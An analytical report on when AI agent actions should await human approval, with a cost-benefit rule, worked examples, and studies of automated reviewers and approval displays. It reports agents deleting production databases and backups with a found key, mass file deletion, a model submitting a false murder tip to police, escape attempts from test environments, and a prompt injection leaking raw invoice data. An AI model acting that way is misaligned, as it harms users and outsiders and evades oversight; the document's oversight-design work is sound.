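A lay rescuer may press a shock button once in a lifetime, and so has no chance to form a habit. When requiring a button press harms a patient, it is usually because the rescuer hesitated. In the Dutch recordings, operators failed to deliver 33 advised shocks. A programmer may answer dozens of permission prompts in a day, and usually errs by approving too easily.

People can also check poorly without having formed a habit. Most people in Hosmans and colleagues' simulation had probably never used an AED, yet they caught a bystander touching the manikin only 23% of the time. That is not far above the professional testers' 17% early in their sessions. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but in both cases a machine had just prompted people to press, and most did. Shorter sessions and fewer prompts would not change that.

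Both groups also tend towards the more harmful error. For rescuers, that is failing to give a shock. For people supervising an AI agent, it is a mistaken approval, which can cause permanent damage, whereas a mistaken refusal usually means another attempt. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. To reduce harm, defibrillator makers therefore have to get rescuers to press the button more readily, and designers of permission prompts have to get users to refuse the few dangerous actions.

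## Choose which AI actions must wait for a person

To choose which actions should wait for a person, a designer has to compare the losses that an authorisation step prevents with the losses it causes. A permission prompt that stops only one dangerous action in seven can still be worth showing if that action would do enough damage. If the worst outcome is a few minutes of rework, even a prompt that stops nearly all bad actions can waste money.

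### The decision rule

An authorisation step is worth having when:

p·c·W > (1 − p)·r·R + d

The left side is the average loss that the step prevents each time the machine proposes an action. Here p is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, c is the catch rate, and W is the loss from one wrong action. The right side is the average loss that the step causes. The share of proposed actions that are right is 1 − p, r is the share of those that are lost, and R is the loss from one lost action. Finally, d is the loss from delay and attention per action, which the organisation bears whether the action is right or wrong.

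All the losses must be in the same unit, such as dollars or a patient's chance of survival. W should include harm to people outside the organisation and leave out any damage that someone can cheaply repair. The rule uses averages, so it treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million like a certain loss of $1,000. A company that would go bankrupt from losing $1 million should therefore set W above $1 million.

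### A worked example

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions is wrong, and the person never refuses a right one. Each prompt takes ten seconds of an engineer's time at $72 an hour, which costs $0.20. If the engineer catches 13.6% of wrong actions, like the professional testers in Anthropic's seeded test, the step breaks even when:

0.001 × 0.136 × W = $0.20  
W = about $1,470

On these assumptions, the prompt is worth showing only for actions that would lose more than $1,470 if they were wrong. The threshold depends heavily on the catch rate:

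| Reviewer | Catch rate | Loss at which the step breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | $4,000 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $1,470 |
| Person who matches the automated reviewer | 89% | $225 |

An automated reviewer also costs much less per check than an engineer does. If a check costs one cent, it breaks even when the loss it could prevent is about $11, so the reviewer is worth running on nearly every action.

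Once the reviewer is running, people have far fewer dangerous commands left to catch. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people stopped only 6 of those 116. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, people would make fewer than six extra catches per million actions, and a ten-second prompt before each action would break even only if each catch prevented a loss of about $35,000. Users who know their own projects may catch more than the testers did, which would lower the break-even figure.

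The threshold also depends on the other assumptions. If the engineer needs a further minute to regain concentration after each interruption, the average tester's threshold rises from $1,470 to about $10,300. Refusing 1% of right actions has a smaller effect, raising the threshold to about $1,840 if each refusal costs $5 while the agent finds another way.

A designer can lower the threshold by asking the engineer only about actions that are more likely to be wrong. If one in 50 of the actions that reach the engineer is wrong, instead of one in 1,000, the average tester's threshold falls to about $74. Claude Code already does something roughly similar. According to Anthropic, its auto mode falls back to manual approval when the automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that is blocked repeatedly is probably more likely than usual to propose something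 dangerous, so reviewing its actions is a better use of a person's time than reviewing routine commands.

### Why the shock button comes out differently

The Dutch defibrillator recordings provide real values for most of the rule. About 4% of shock advice was wrong, people stopped 41% of the wrong shocks, and 3.9% of the correct shocks were lost. Wrong proposals were 40 times as common as in the AI example and people caught three times the share of them, which should both strengthen the case for a shock button.

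It still fails for patients in cardiac arrest, because of what the two errors cost. For every 18 needless shocks that people stopped, 41 needed ones were lost. The two types of AED take similar times to deliver a shock, so d is close to zero, and the rule becomes:

18 × W > 41 × R  
W > about 2.3 × R

A needless shock would therefore have to do at least 2.3 times as much harm as a missed one. In the earlier estimate, missing one shock lowered a patient's chance of survival by about five to seven percentage points. A needless shock would have to lower it by about 11 to 16 points, but patients who received one had only about a 5% chance of survival to begin with.

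For most AI actions, by contrast, R is small and W is sometimes very large. The shock button also looks better when the patient has only fainted, because R is then zero.

### Sorting actions before asking

A designer can't work out the rule again for every command, so the software has to sort actions into groups. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common arrangement they call an "Approval Gate". The software first blocks any action that matches a forbidden list, then runs any that matches a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person.

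They suggest sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do. Both affect W, but neither covers the rest of the rule. An irreversible, damaging action is a poor candidate for a prompt if the person who receives it can't tell a right action from a wrong one, or if waiting would do more damage than the action.

The list of forbidden actions matters as much as the prompts. Anthropic has designed its automated reviewer never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. That takes more effort than pressing "approve", so the user is less likely to do it out of habit.

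### Deleting a production database

*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. A developer who knew independently which database customers were using could have prevented this, provided that the approval prompt identified the database.

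Suppose such a deletion would cost the company $200,000, and one proposed deletion in 1,000 is wrong. At the testers' catch rate, a prompt saves an average of about $27 per deletion, which would pay for 22 minutes of an engineer's time. The company clearly should ask an engineer, who should take much longer than ten seconds to answer.

However, a good backup would save even more. If it reduced the loss from $200,000 to $2,000, the average loss per proposed deletion would fall from $200 to $2, a saving of $198. The prompt would then save only 27 cents, barely more than the cost of reading it. A company without a tested backup should therefore set one up before it redesigns its prompts.

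The backup protects the data only if the agent can't delete it too. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes an agent doing a routine task at a startup called PocketOS. The agent found an access key in the company's code and used it to delete the production database and then its backups. An approval step for deletions would have had to cover commands that used this key. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach would have been simpler and would not have depended on anyone's attention.

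A veto step is much less useful if the countdown starts at the same time as the deletion. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost more than 4,600 files. The agent should wait for permission, or give notice well before it deletes the first file.

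An automated reviewer can also help with deletions. Anthropic reports that, in a long session at the company, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised processors. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Even so, Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes production changes personally is sensible when the possible loss exceeds the $35,000 threshold.

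### Sending a large payment

If the company can't get a payment back, W is roughly the amount paid. R is usually small, because most bills can wait a few hours without a penalty. The person asked to approve it may also know something the agent doesn't, such as whether the goods arrived or whether the supplier really changed its bank account.

The amount at stake should determine how thoroughly the person checks, as well as whether the agent asks. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong. An employee can glance at the prompt for ten seconds and catch 13.6% of the wrong payments, or spend ten minutes phoning the supplier on a number the company already had and catch 90%. The second catch rate is an assumption, and the call costs $12 at the same wage:

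| Payment | Average net gain from a glance | Average net gain from a call |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$0.06 | −$11.10 |
| $5,000 | $0.48 | −$7.50 |
| $100,000 | $13.40 | $78.00 |

The glance breaks even at $1,470, and the call becomes the better choice at about $15,400. A company that uses the same quick prompt for every payment checks small payments too carefully and large ones not carefully enough.

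With a fixed threshold for each payment, an agent can pay out $14,000 in ten payments of $1,400 without triggering a prompt. This could happen because the agent splits a bill for an innocent reason or because a fraudster sends several small invoices. The company should therefore also limit the total that the agent can pay to one recipient, or in one day, without asking.

The threshold also depends on where the request came from. Far more than one in 1,000 invoices emailed by unknown senders may be fraudulent. If one in 20 is, a $12 phone call is worthwhile for any payment above about $270.

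### Isolating a computer under attack

When security software detects that an attacker has taken over a computer, it can cut that computer off from the network so the attack can't spread. An AI agent that monitors a company's systems might propose this at three in the morning, when waiting for permission could do more damage than any other option.

Suppose 30% of the agent's alarms are false. Isolating a healthy laptop costs $200 in lost work before someone reconnects it. An analyst takes ten minutes to respond, and during that time a real attack does a further $5,000 of damage on average. Even if the analyst recognised every false alarm, the step would save only $60 per alarm:

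Prevented: 0.30 × $200 = $60  
Caused by the delay: 0.70 × $5,000 = $3,500

The agent should isolate the laptop immediately and let the analyst reconnect it afterwards. The immediate isolation resembles a fully automatic AED's shock, except that the company can undo it if it was a mistake.

With the same alarms and delay, asking permission becomes worthwhile if wrongly isolating a computer would cost the company more than about $11,700. Isolating a machine that controls a factory line could easily cost more than that, and the AI should wait for permission to isolate one that displays hospital patients' vital signs on grounds of safety alone. The company could also reduce the cost of asking by having an analyst on duty at night. If the analyst answered within one minute and the damage grew steadily, the threshold would fall to about $1,170.

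Anthropic uses automatic intervention to contain its own models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate program that detects when a model aggressively tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets access to the internet. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm interrupts a test that researchers can run again, while a delay could let the model reach other people's computers.

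### Submitting a report to an authority

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller AI models, told Philadelphia police that it might have information about a murder. It was running an automated test in which it invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, had a form for tips from the public.

The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m.

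Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not rule out ordinary web forms. A list of forbidden actions protects only against actions its writer thought of, and a form that sends a false statement to the police can look like any other web form.

The tip did little damage. The police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". But Anthropic discovered the tip only on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the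 spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent weeks on it before learning it was false.

The model in this test was inventing content, so any tip it proposed would have been false (p = 1), and there were no correct tips to lose. Under the rule, even a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate would have been worth $0.20 of attention if a false tip cost more than $1.47. Blocking the submission automatically would have been better still, because nobody needed to judge whether a made-up murder tip was true. An authorisation step would have had the same effect in an automated test with nobody watching, since an unanswered prompt stops the action.

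An agent that files genuine reports should request approval early, because a company may have to send a tax return or notify a regulator of stolen customer data by a deadline, and a late approval can lead to a fine. The agent should ask someone who knows the facts. The approver for a notice about stolen data, for example, should know which records the thief took, not just whether the form is complete.

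Reports to authorities also show why W has to include harm to outsiders. The police would have paid for the investigation, and the victim's family might have had false hope, while Anthropic would have avoided an approval prompt. A company that counts only its own losses will ask for approval too rarely when other people bear the consequences.

### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes a person can't give permission in time because they are the one in danger. The F-16 fighter has an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

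The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving at least ten pilots. In one rescue, during a 2016 training flight over Arizona, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The instructor repeatedly radioed the student to recover, but the system had to pull the aircraft out.

An authorisation step would be useless for such a pilot. Someone who is unconscious can't press a button, so r would be 1, and each lost action would mean a death and a destroyed aircraft. A warning alone would also fail, because the pilot couldn't respond to it.

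The designers also had to guard against needless interventions. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that took over too readily could endanger them or lead them to switch it off. So the system waits until after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. This makes needless interventions rare without requiring anyone's permission, and a conscious pilot can still override the system. As with the response buttons on a wearable defibrillator, a person who uses the override is evidently awake.

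The Air Force's count includes only rescues, so it doesn't show how often the system pulls up needlessly. But needless pull-ups would have to be very common or very dangerous to outweigh the ten lives saved.

Designers should skip the request for permission when waiting causes the damage, as it does during an attack on a network, but not merely because an AI agent works fast. The F-16 has to pull up within seconds because the ground is close. PocketOS's agent also took seconds to delete a database, but the company would have lost nothing if the deletion had waited until the next morning.

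### What EU law requires

A designer isn't always free to follow the rule. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it calls high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can get a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control.

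Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. A stop button is a veto step, and the power to reverse a decision helps only after the system has made it. A company could therefore comply without a permission prompt for every action, as long as the people overseeing the system can really intervene. Most coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act, because that category depends mainly on what people use a system for, not on how much damage it could do to a database.

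The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not apply in some of the places where a false match would do the most harm.

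A second reviewer helps most if the two make their mistakes independently. In that case, two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of wrong matches would together catch about 25%, because the second would find 13.6% of what the first missed. The gain may be much smaller if the second reviewer knows that the first agreed, or if both look at the same blurred image. The requirement to check separately therefore matters more than the number of reviewers. Two reviewers would also reject more correct matches than one, because either can block a match.

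These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed them until December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and until August 2, 2028 for AI systems that form part of products already covered by EU safety law.

### Whether someone must answer for the decision

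The rule is based only on errors, delay and attention, and some people would say it leaves out the main reason for involving a person, which is to have someone answerable for the decision. When a public agency stops someone's benefits or an employer dismisses a worker, the person affected may want an explanation from somebody who could have decided otherwise. A court can question an official and an employer can discipline one, but neither can do this to a language model. On this view, a person should make such decisions even if they would seldom catch an error.

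The argument is strongest when a decision depends on values as well as facts. An official deciding whether to separate a child from its parents must weigh considerations on which reasonable people disagree, so there may be no correct answer against which to measure a catch rate. A family may reasonably object to a machine making that judgement even if the official would usually have agreed with it.

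Accountability can also prevent errors before a prompt appears. A manager who must answer for an agent's payments has a reason to test the agent properly and limit what it can spend. Judging the manager's contribution by the catch rate at the prompt would miss these benefits.

Naming a person as responsible for a decision doesn't give them control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares an operator in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. The company that built the system and the managers who decided how to use it are then better protected than the operator.

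A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

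The same problem is easier to see in Anthropic's seeded test, where 910 of 1,053 testers (86%) approved a clearly dangerous command. When so many people make the same mistake, a company that chose to rely on a prompt should have expected it. The company could blame a careless employee for approving the action, but replacing that employee is unlikely to help.

Someone can also be held responsible without an authorisation step. Nobody approved the false murder tip before Claude sent it, but Philadelphia police still criticised Anthropic, which had set up the test and written the instructions. Similarly, a company can name the manager who decides which actions its agents may take without permission. That manager has more influence over the outcome than someone who sees a single prompt, and has time to think about the decision.

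If an organisation wants the approver to share responsibility, it has to give that person enough information and time, and the power to refuse without being punished for the delay. An engineer who approves the deletion of a database clearly labelled "production" can fairly be expected to explain why. A user who approves a setup script is much less responsible if the prompt never showed what the script would do.

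## Build the authorisation step

An approver can share responsibility only if they have enough information and time, which depends on how the designer builds the step. The designer has to decide how much one approval covers, how many requests reach the person, what each request displays and what happens when nobody answers.

### What one approval covers

An approval can cover a single command, a whole plan, or a class of actions such as "any command that runs the tests".

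Approval of a single command is the easiest to enforce, because the software can compare what the user approved with what it is about to run. But a harmless-looking command can complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Misled by text in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look right, and only the earlier copying step reveals the problem.

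A plan shows the user what the agent intends to do overall, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. But the agent may later run a command that wasn't in the plan, so a designer can use the approved plan to limit what the agent can do. If the user approves a plan to delete temporary files in the test folder, the software can allow deletions there and ask again before deleting anything elsewhere.

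Approving a class of actions saves the most prompts, but people easily make the class too broad. In Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, an agent called Work offers both "Continue", which approves one action, and "Always allow", which authorises that function for the session. If the function is sending email, a user who chooses "Always allow" for a note to a colleague may also be authorising a message to a customer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let the coding agent Codex run any command beginning with "python". According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules this broad while it is on but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code-formatting tool.

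Permission for a class of actions should also end with the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of "dots", agents that run continuously and handle recurring work. In one test, a dot did a first task, several related tasks and then a final one, and its permissions often changed along the way without the user saying so. The dot moderately overstepped its permissions in 8.6% of runs with five related tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten, but never severely. In another test, dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases where a permission changed explicitly. An expiry date on each permission would make each change explicit.

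The timing of a request affects how much the person can know about the action. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, recommends asking immediately before a risky action instead of at the start of the task. It also recommends combining several risky actions into one request if they are imminent and well defined, but not if later steps are still unclear. An agent should therefore ask once to delete 14 named files, instead of asking 14 times or asking to delete "whatever is no longer needed".

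### Who screens the requests first

An automated reviewer can approve routine actions so that a person sees only the few that need judgement. Anthropic described its first version of such a reviewer, for Claude Code, in March 2026. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without review. These actions can do little damage, and the user can inspect and undo the edits. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

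The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions from its staff and on artificial attempts to send private data outside the company:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
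|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose ten actions in every 10,000 go beyond what the user wanted, and each false block costs $0.20 while the agent finds another way:

False blocks avoided: 10,000 × (8.5% − 0.4%) = 810, worth $162  
Extra overreaching actions missed: 10 × (17% − 6.6%) = about 1  
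Loss at which the second stage stops paying: about $156

On these figures, the second stage is worth using for ordinary coding but not for commands that could damage a production database. A designer could instead have a person review every such command that the first stage flags. The exact threshold is uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real overreaching actions to test.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the tool results because they might contain hostile instructions. Including both made the reviewer worse at spotting overreach. When the reviewer saw only the proposed actions, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

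Because of this choice, if an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. A source other than the agent can supply some of the missing facts. After the safety company Apollo Research tested a later version with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

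OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, Auto-review, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can work without asking. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the sandbox's effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The agent stayed in the sandbox for 9,280 of them and needed permission to go outside it for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

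Without Auto-review, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. In a separate test, Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions. But it doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, so users should make sure the agent can't reach anything there that they aren't willing to lose.

Neither company presents its reviewer as enough for every action. Some of Anthropic's customers still check high-stakes changes themselves, as the company advises. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches production systems. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their habits may not be typical. The manager's rule still makes sense, because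 a sender usually knows things about a colleague that an automated reviewer can't find in the code.

### How many requests one person can judge

Screening also protects the attention of the person who handles the remaining requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate:

q = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K))

Here q is the chance that the reviewer judges the nth request properly, and K is the number of requests they can handle before they tire. Each request beyond K lowers q by two percentage points, until q reaches 20%.

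Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 25 and an agent proposes 100 actions in a day. The reviewer judges the first 25 perfectly. By the 45th, q has fallen to 60%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day, a reviewer who sees all 100 actions catches about 56% of the dangerous ones.

Now suppose an automated filter forwards only 30 of the 100 actions, but those 30 include 80% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer is still fresh and catches 99% of the dangerous actions they see, so the filter and reviewer together stop about 79% of all dangerous actions. The system stops more dangerous actions when it asks the reviewer less often, even though a fifth of the dangerous ones now run without a human check.

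Turan's own simulation gave a similar result for 125 coding actions that an AI model had scored for risk. When the reviewer's capacity was 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. The 64% isn't a good target for designers, because Turan chose mostly difficult cases, and a guard ought to stop 83 of the 125 actions or refer them to a person.

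Turan assumed a formula for fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and the advantage of asking less follows from that formula. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, but the professional testers in Anthropic's seeded test caught only 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. A reviewer with those catch rates would stop 11% of the dangerous actions by reviewing all 100 and about 14% by using the filter. Fewer prompts help a little, but people who miss most dangerous requests even when fresh need better requests to review.

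A designer should still limit how many requests one person gets in a day and decide what happens to the rest. The extra requests can wait or go to a colleague. Approving them automatically would remove the human check on the days when the agent sends the most requests.

### What the request shows

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters in an experiment published in November 2026. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different display. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent working with email, documents or purchases, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the requests broke the user's rules and six were harmless.

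| What the request displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's rules and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

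In the invoice example, the consequence display shows the user's instruction to send summary totals only, the exact file and recipient, and the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Participants could open the log entries behind that sentence. The display's facts came from the software's records, not from the agent's account, and participants decided for themselves whether the action broke the instruction.

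Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with the short description to 32.5% (39 of 120) with the full log. Arranging the same facts around the consequence lowered them further, to 29 of 120, but this difference could be due to chance. After adjusting for the type and order of the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Participants were also about five seconds faster with the consequence display than with the log. The consequence display didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps, as participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

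People who caught more dangerous requests also refused more harmless ones, so the consequence display isn't right for every action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, a person's time costs $72 an hour, and refusing a correct action costs $5. Compared with the short description, the consequence display then adds about $0.34 in time and $0.29 in wrongly refused actions per request. It catches an extra 31% of wrong actions, so it is worth using when a wrong action would lose more than about $2,000. The real threshold is probably higher, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious.

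The consequence display needs software that tracks where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues also tested that software as an automatic gate, without human reviewers. It classified each action as allowed, forbidden or unknown, and blocked everything except the allowed actions. With one agent, forbidden effects fell from 52 of 120 runs to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. When the researchers hid part of the record from the software, it classified more cases as unknown, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

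They suggest sending the unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. The person may be able to supply it. For example, if the software can't tell where a spreadsheet came from, the employee who made it can say.

### What silence means

Someone who doesn't answer a request may be asleep, in a meeting or ignoring the message. The software can then block the action (the permit arrangement), go ahead after a countdown (the veto arrangement), or pass the request to somebody else.

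The decision rule's quantities can help with the choice between going ahead without an answer and refusing. The expected loss is p × W from going ahead and (1 − p) × R from refusing.

| Unanswered request | Cost of going ahead | Cost of refusing | Cheaper default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old production backups | 0.001 × $200,000 = $200 | About $1 for another day's storage | Refuse |
| Pay a known supplier $20,000 today to avoid a $500 late fee | 0.001 × $20,000 = $20 | About $500 | Go ahead |
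| Pay an unknown sender $20,000 today to avoid a $500 late fee | 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000 | 0.95 × $500 = $475 | Refuse |

The two payments differ only in the chance of fraud, yet they need opposite defaults. Both are also worth passing on, because a colleague in finance could settle the matter before the end of the day. That only works if the colleague knows enough to judge the payment. If the request goes to whoever is online, someone who knows less than the first person may quickly approve it.

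A countdown gives people a veto only if they see it. If a patient wearing a defibrillator doesn't respond to the countdown, that is some evidence that they need the shock. But a user who doesn't respond to an AI agent is usually just away, which doesn't indicate whether the action is right. A ten-minute countdown that starts at three in the morning only delays an automatic action. The designer should start the countdown when someone opens the notice, or judge the risk on the assumption that nobody will check the action.

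Existing products differ in what they do when nobody answers. When Claude Code reaches its limit of blocked actions and has no user to ask, it ends the task. OpenAI's sample code from November 2026 stops the agent if a safety check is waiting and the developer has provided no way for a person to answer it. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that ChatGPT's agent can ask for feedback and, in some cases, carry on if the user gives none. Carrying on is sensible when the question is about a preference, such as which font to use, but risky if the user can't tell such a question from a request for permission.

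Refusing by default is less disruptive when the agent can do something useful while it waits. OpenAI's guide recommends that an agent complete as much safe work as it can before asking for approval. An agent preparing a payment can check the invoice, fill in the form and leave only the final click for the user.

The situation can also change while a request waits, so the software should check for relevant changes after approval. OpenAI's sample code does this on a small scale by checking a button's position again after approval and not clicking if the button has moved. A time limit like the DDU-100's helps too.

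### When to ask two people

A second approver is useful when a mistake would do serious damage, waiting does little harm, and the second person can check something the first can't. *Human approval*, a guide from Agno, which makes software for building agents, distinguishes between the user confirming an action and somebody with authority over policy approving it. An employee who asks an agent for access to the payroll system can confirm that this is what they meant, but somebody else should decide whether they get it.

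Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and the first approver catches 60% of the wrong ones. A second approver spends ten minutes, or $12, phoning the supplier, and catches half of those that the first one missed. The second check breaks even at:

0.001 × 0.4 × 0.5 × W = $12  
W = $60,000

The phone call provides new information. If the second approver instead spends the same ten minutes rereading the invoice, they may catch far fewer of the remaining mistakes. If they catch only 5%, the break-even payment rises to $600,000, although the company pays the same wages.

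Two reviewers with the same information may fail on the same cases, as the testers and the automated reviewer tended to in Anthropic's seeded test. Two AI systems may share even more weaknesses. According to *AI to AI code reviews* (2026), Codex's automated reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent it checks, and data on code reviews suggest that such a reviewer leaves fewer comments than one from another company's product. Fewer comments could mean more missed errors or just fewer trivial complaints.

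Choosing reviewers with different attitudes doesn't necessarily solve this. Turan had an AI model play a cautious, a compliance-focused and a pragmatic reviewer, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and compliance-focused reviewers scored 0.71. The cautious and pragmatic reviewers agreed less, scoring 0.42, but the pragmatic one was more lenient, rating 87 of the 125 actions safe, against 45 for the cautious one. If both had to approve an action, the pragmatic reviewer would add little to the cautious one's decisions.

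It is better to give each approver a different question. For a payment, the employee who ordered the goods can confirm that they arrived, while someone in finance confirms the bank account. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own, because each might then assume the other has done the checking. The software should also ask both at once. Even then, if each independently has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, there is only a 64% chance that both will.

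### OpenAI's confirm, supervise and decline tiers

OpenAI combined several of these choices in Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested the agent on 100 ordinary tasks before adding safeguards. The agent made 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

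The company then sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator had to ask for confirmation before actions such as making a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as email services, the user had to supervise it in "watch mode", which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. Operator was supposed to decline some tasks, including bank transactions and buying shares.

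In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, and declined 94% of the tasks it was supposed to decline. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. To get that reduction in practice, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes Operator asked them about. If they caught 60%, as in Yan's experiment with plainly worded prompts, confirmations would stop about 55% of mistakes. At the professional testers' rate, confirmations would stop about 13%. Watch mode has the same limitation, because it detects whether the user is present but not whether they are paying attention.

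ChatGPT agent, the broader product that replaced the Operator research preview in July 2025, kept all three tiers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, in tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91% of relevant actions overall and before every financial transaction. It declined 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, so the confirmation step served as a backup for the roughly one in nine that it didn't decline.

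The tiers have since changed. *Computer use*, which is for developers building their own agents, sets out three levels:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The last step of changing a password, or getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent asks immediately before acting | Deleting data, sending a message, completing a financial transaction |
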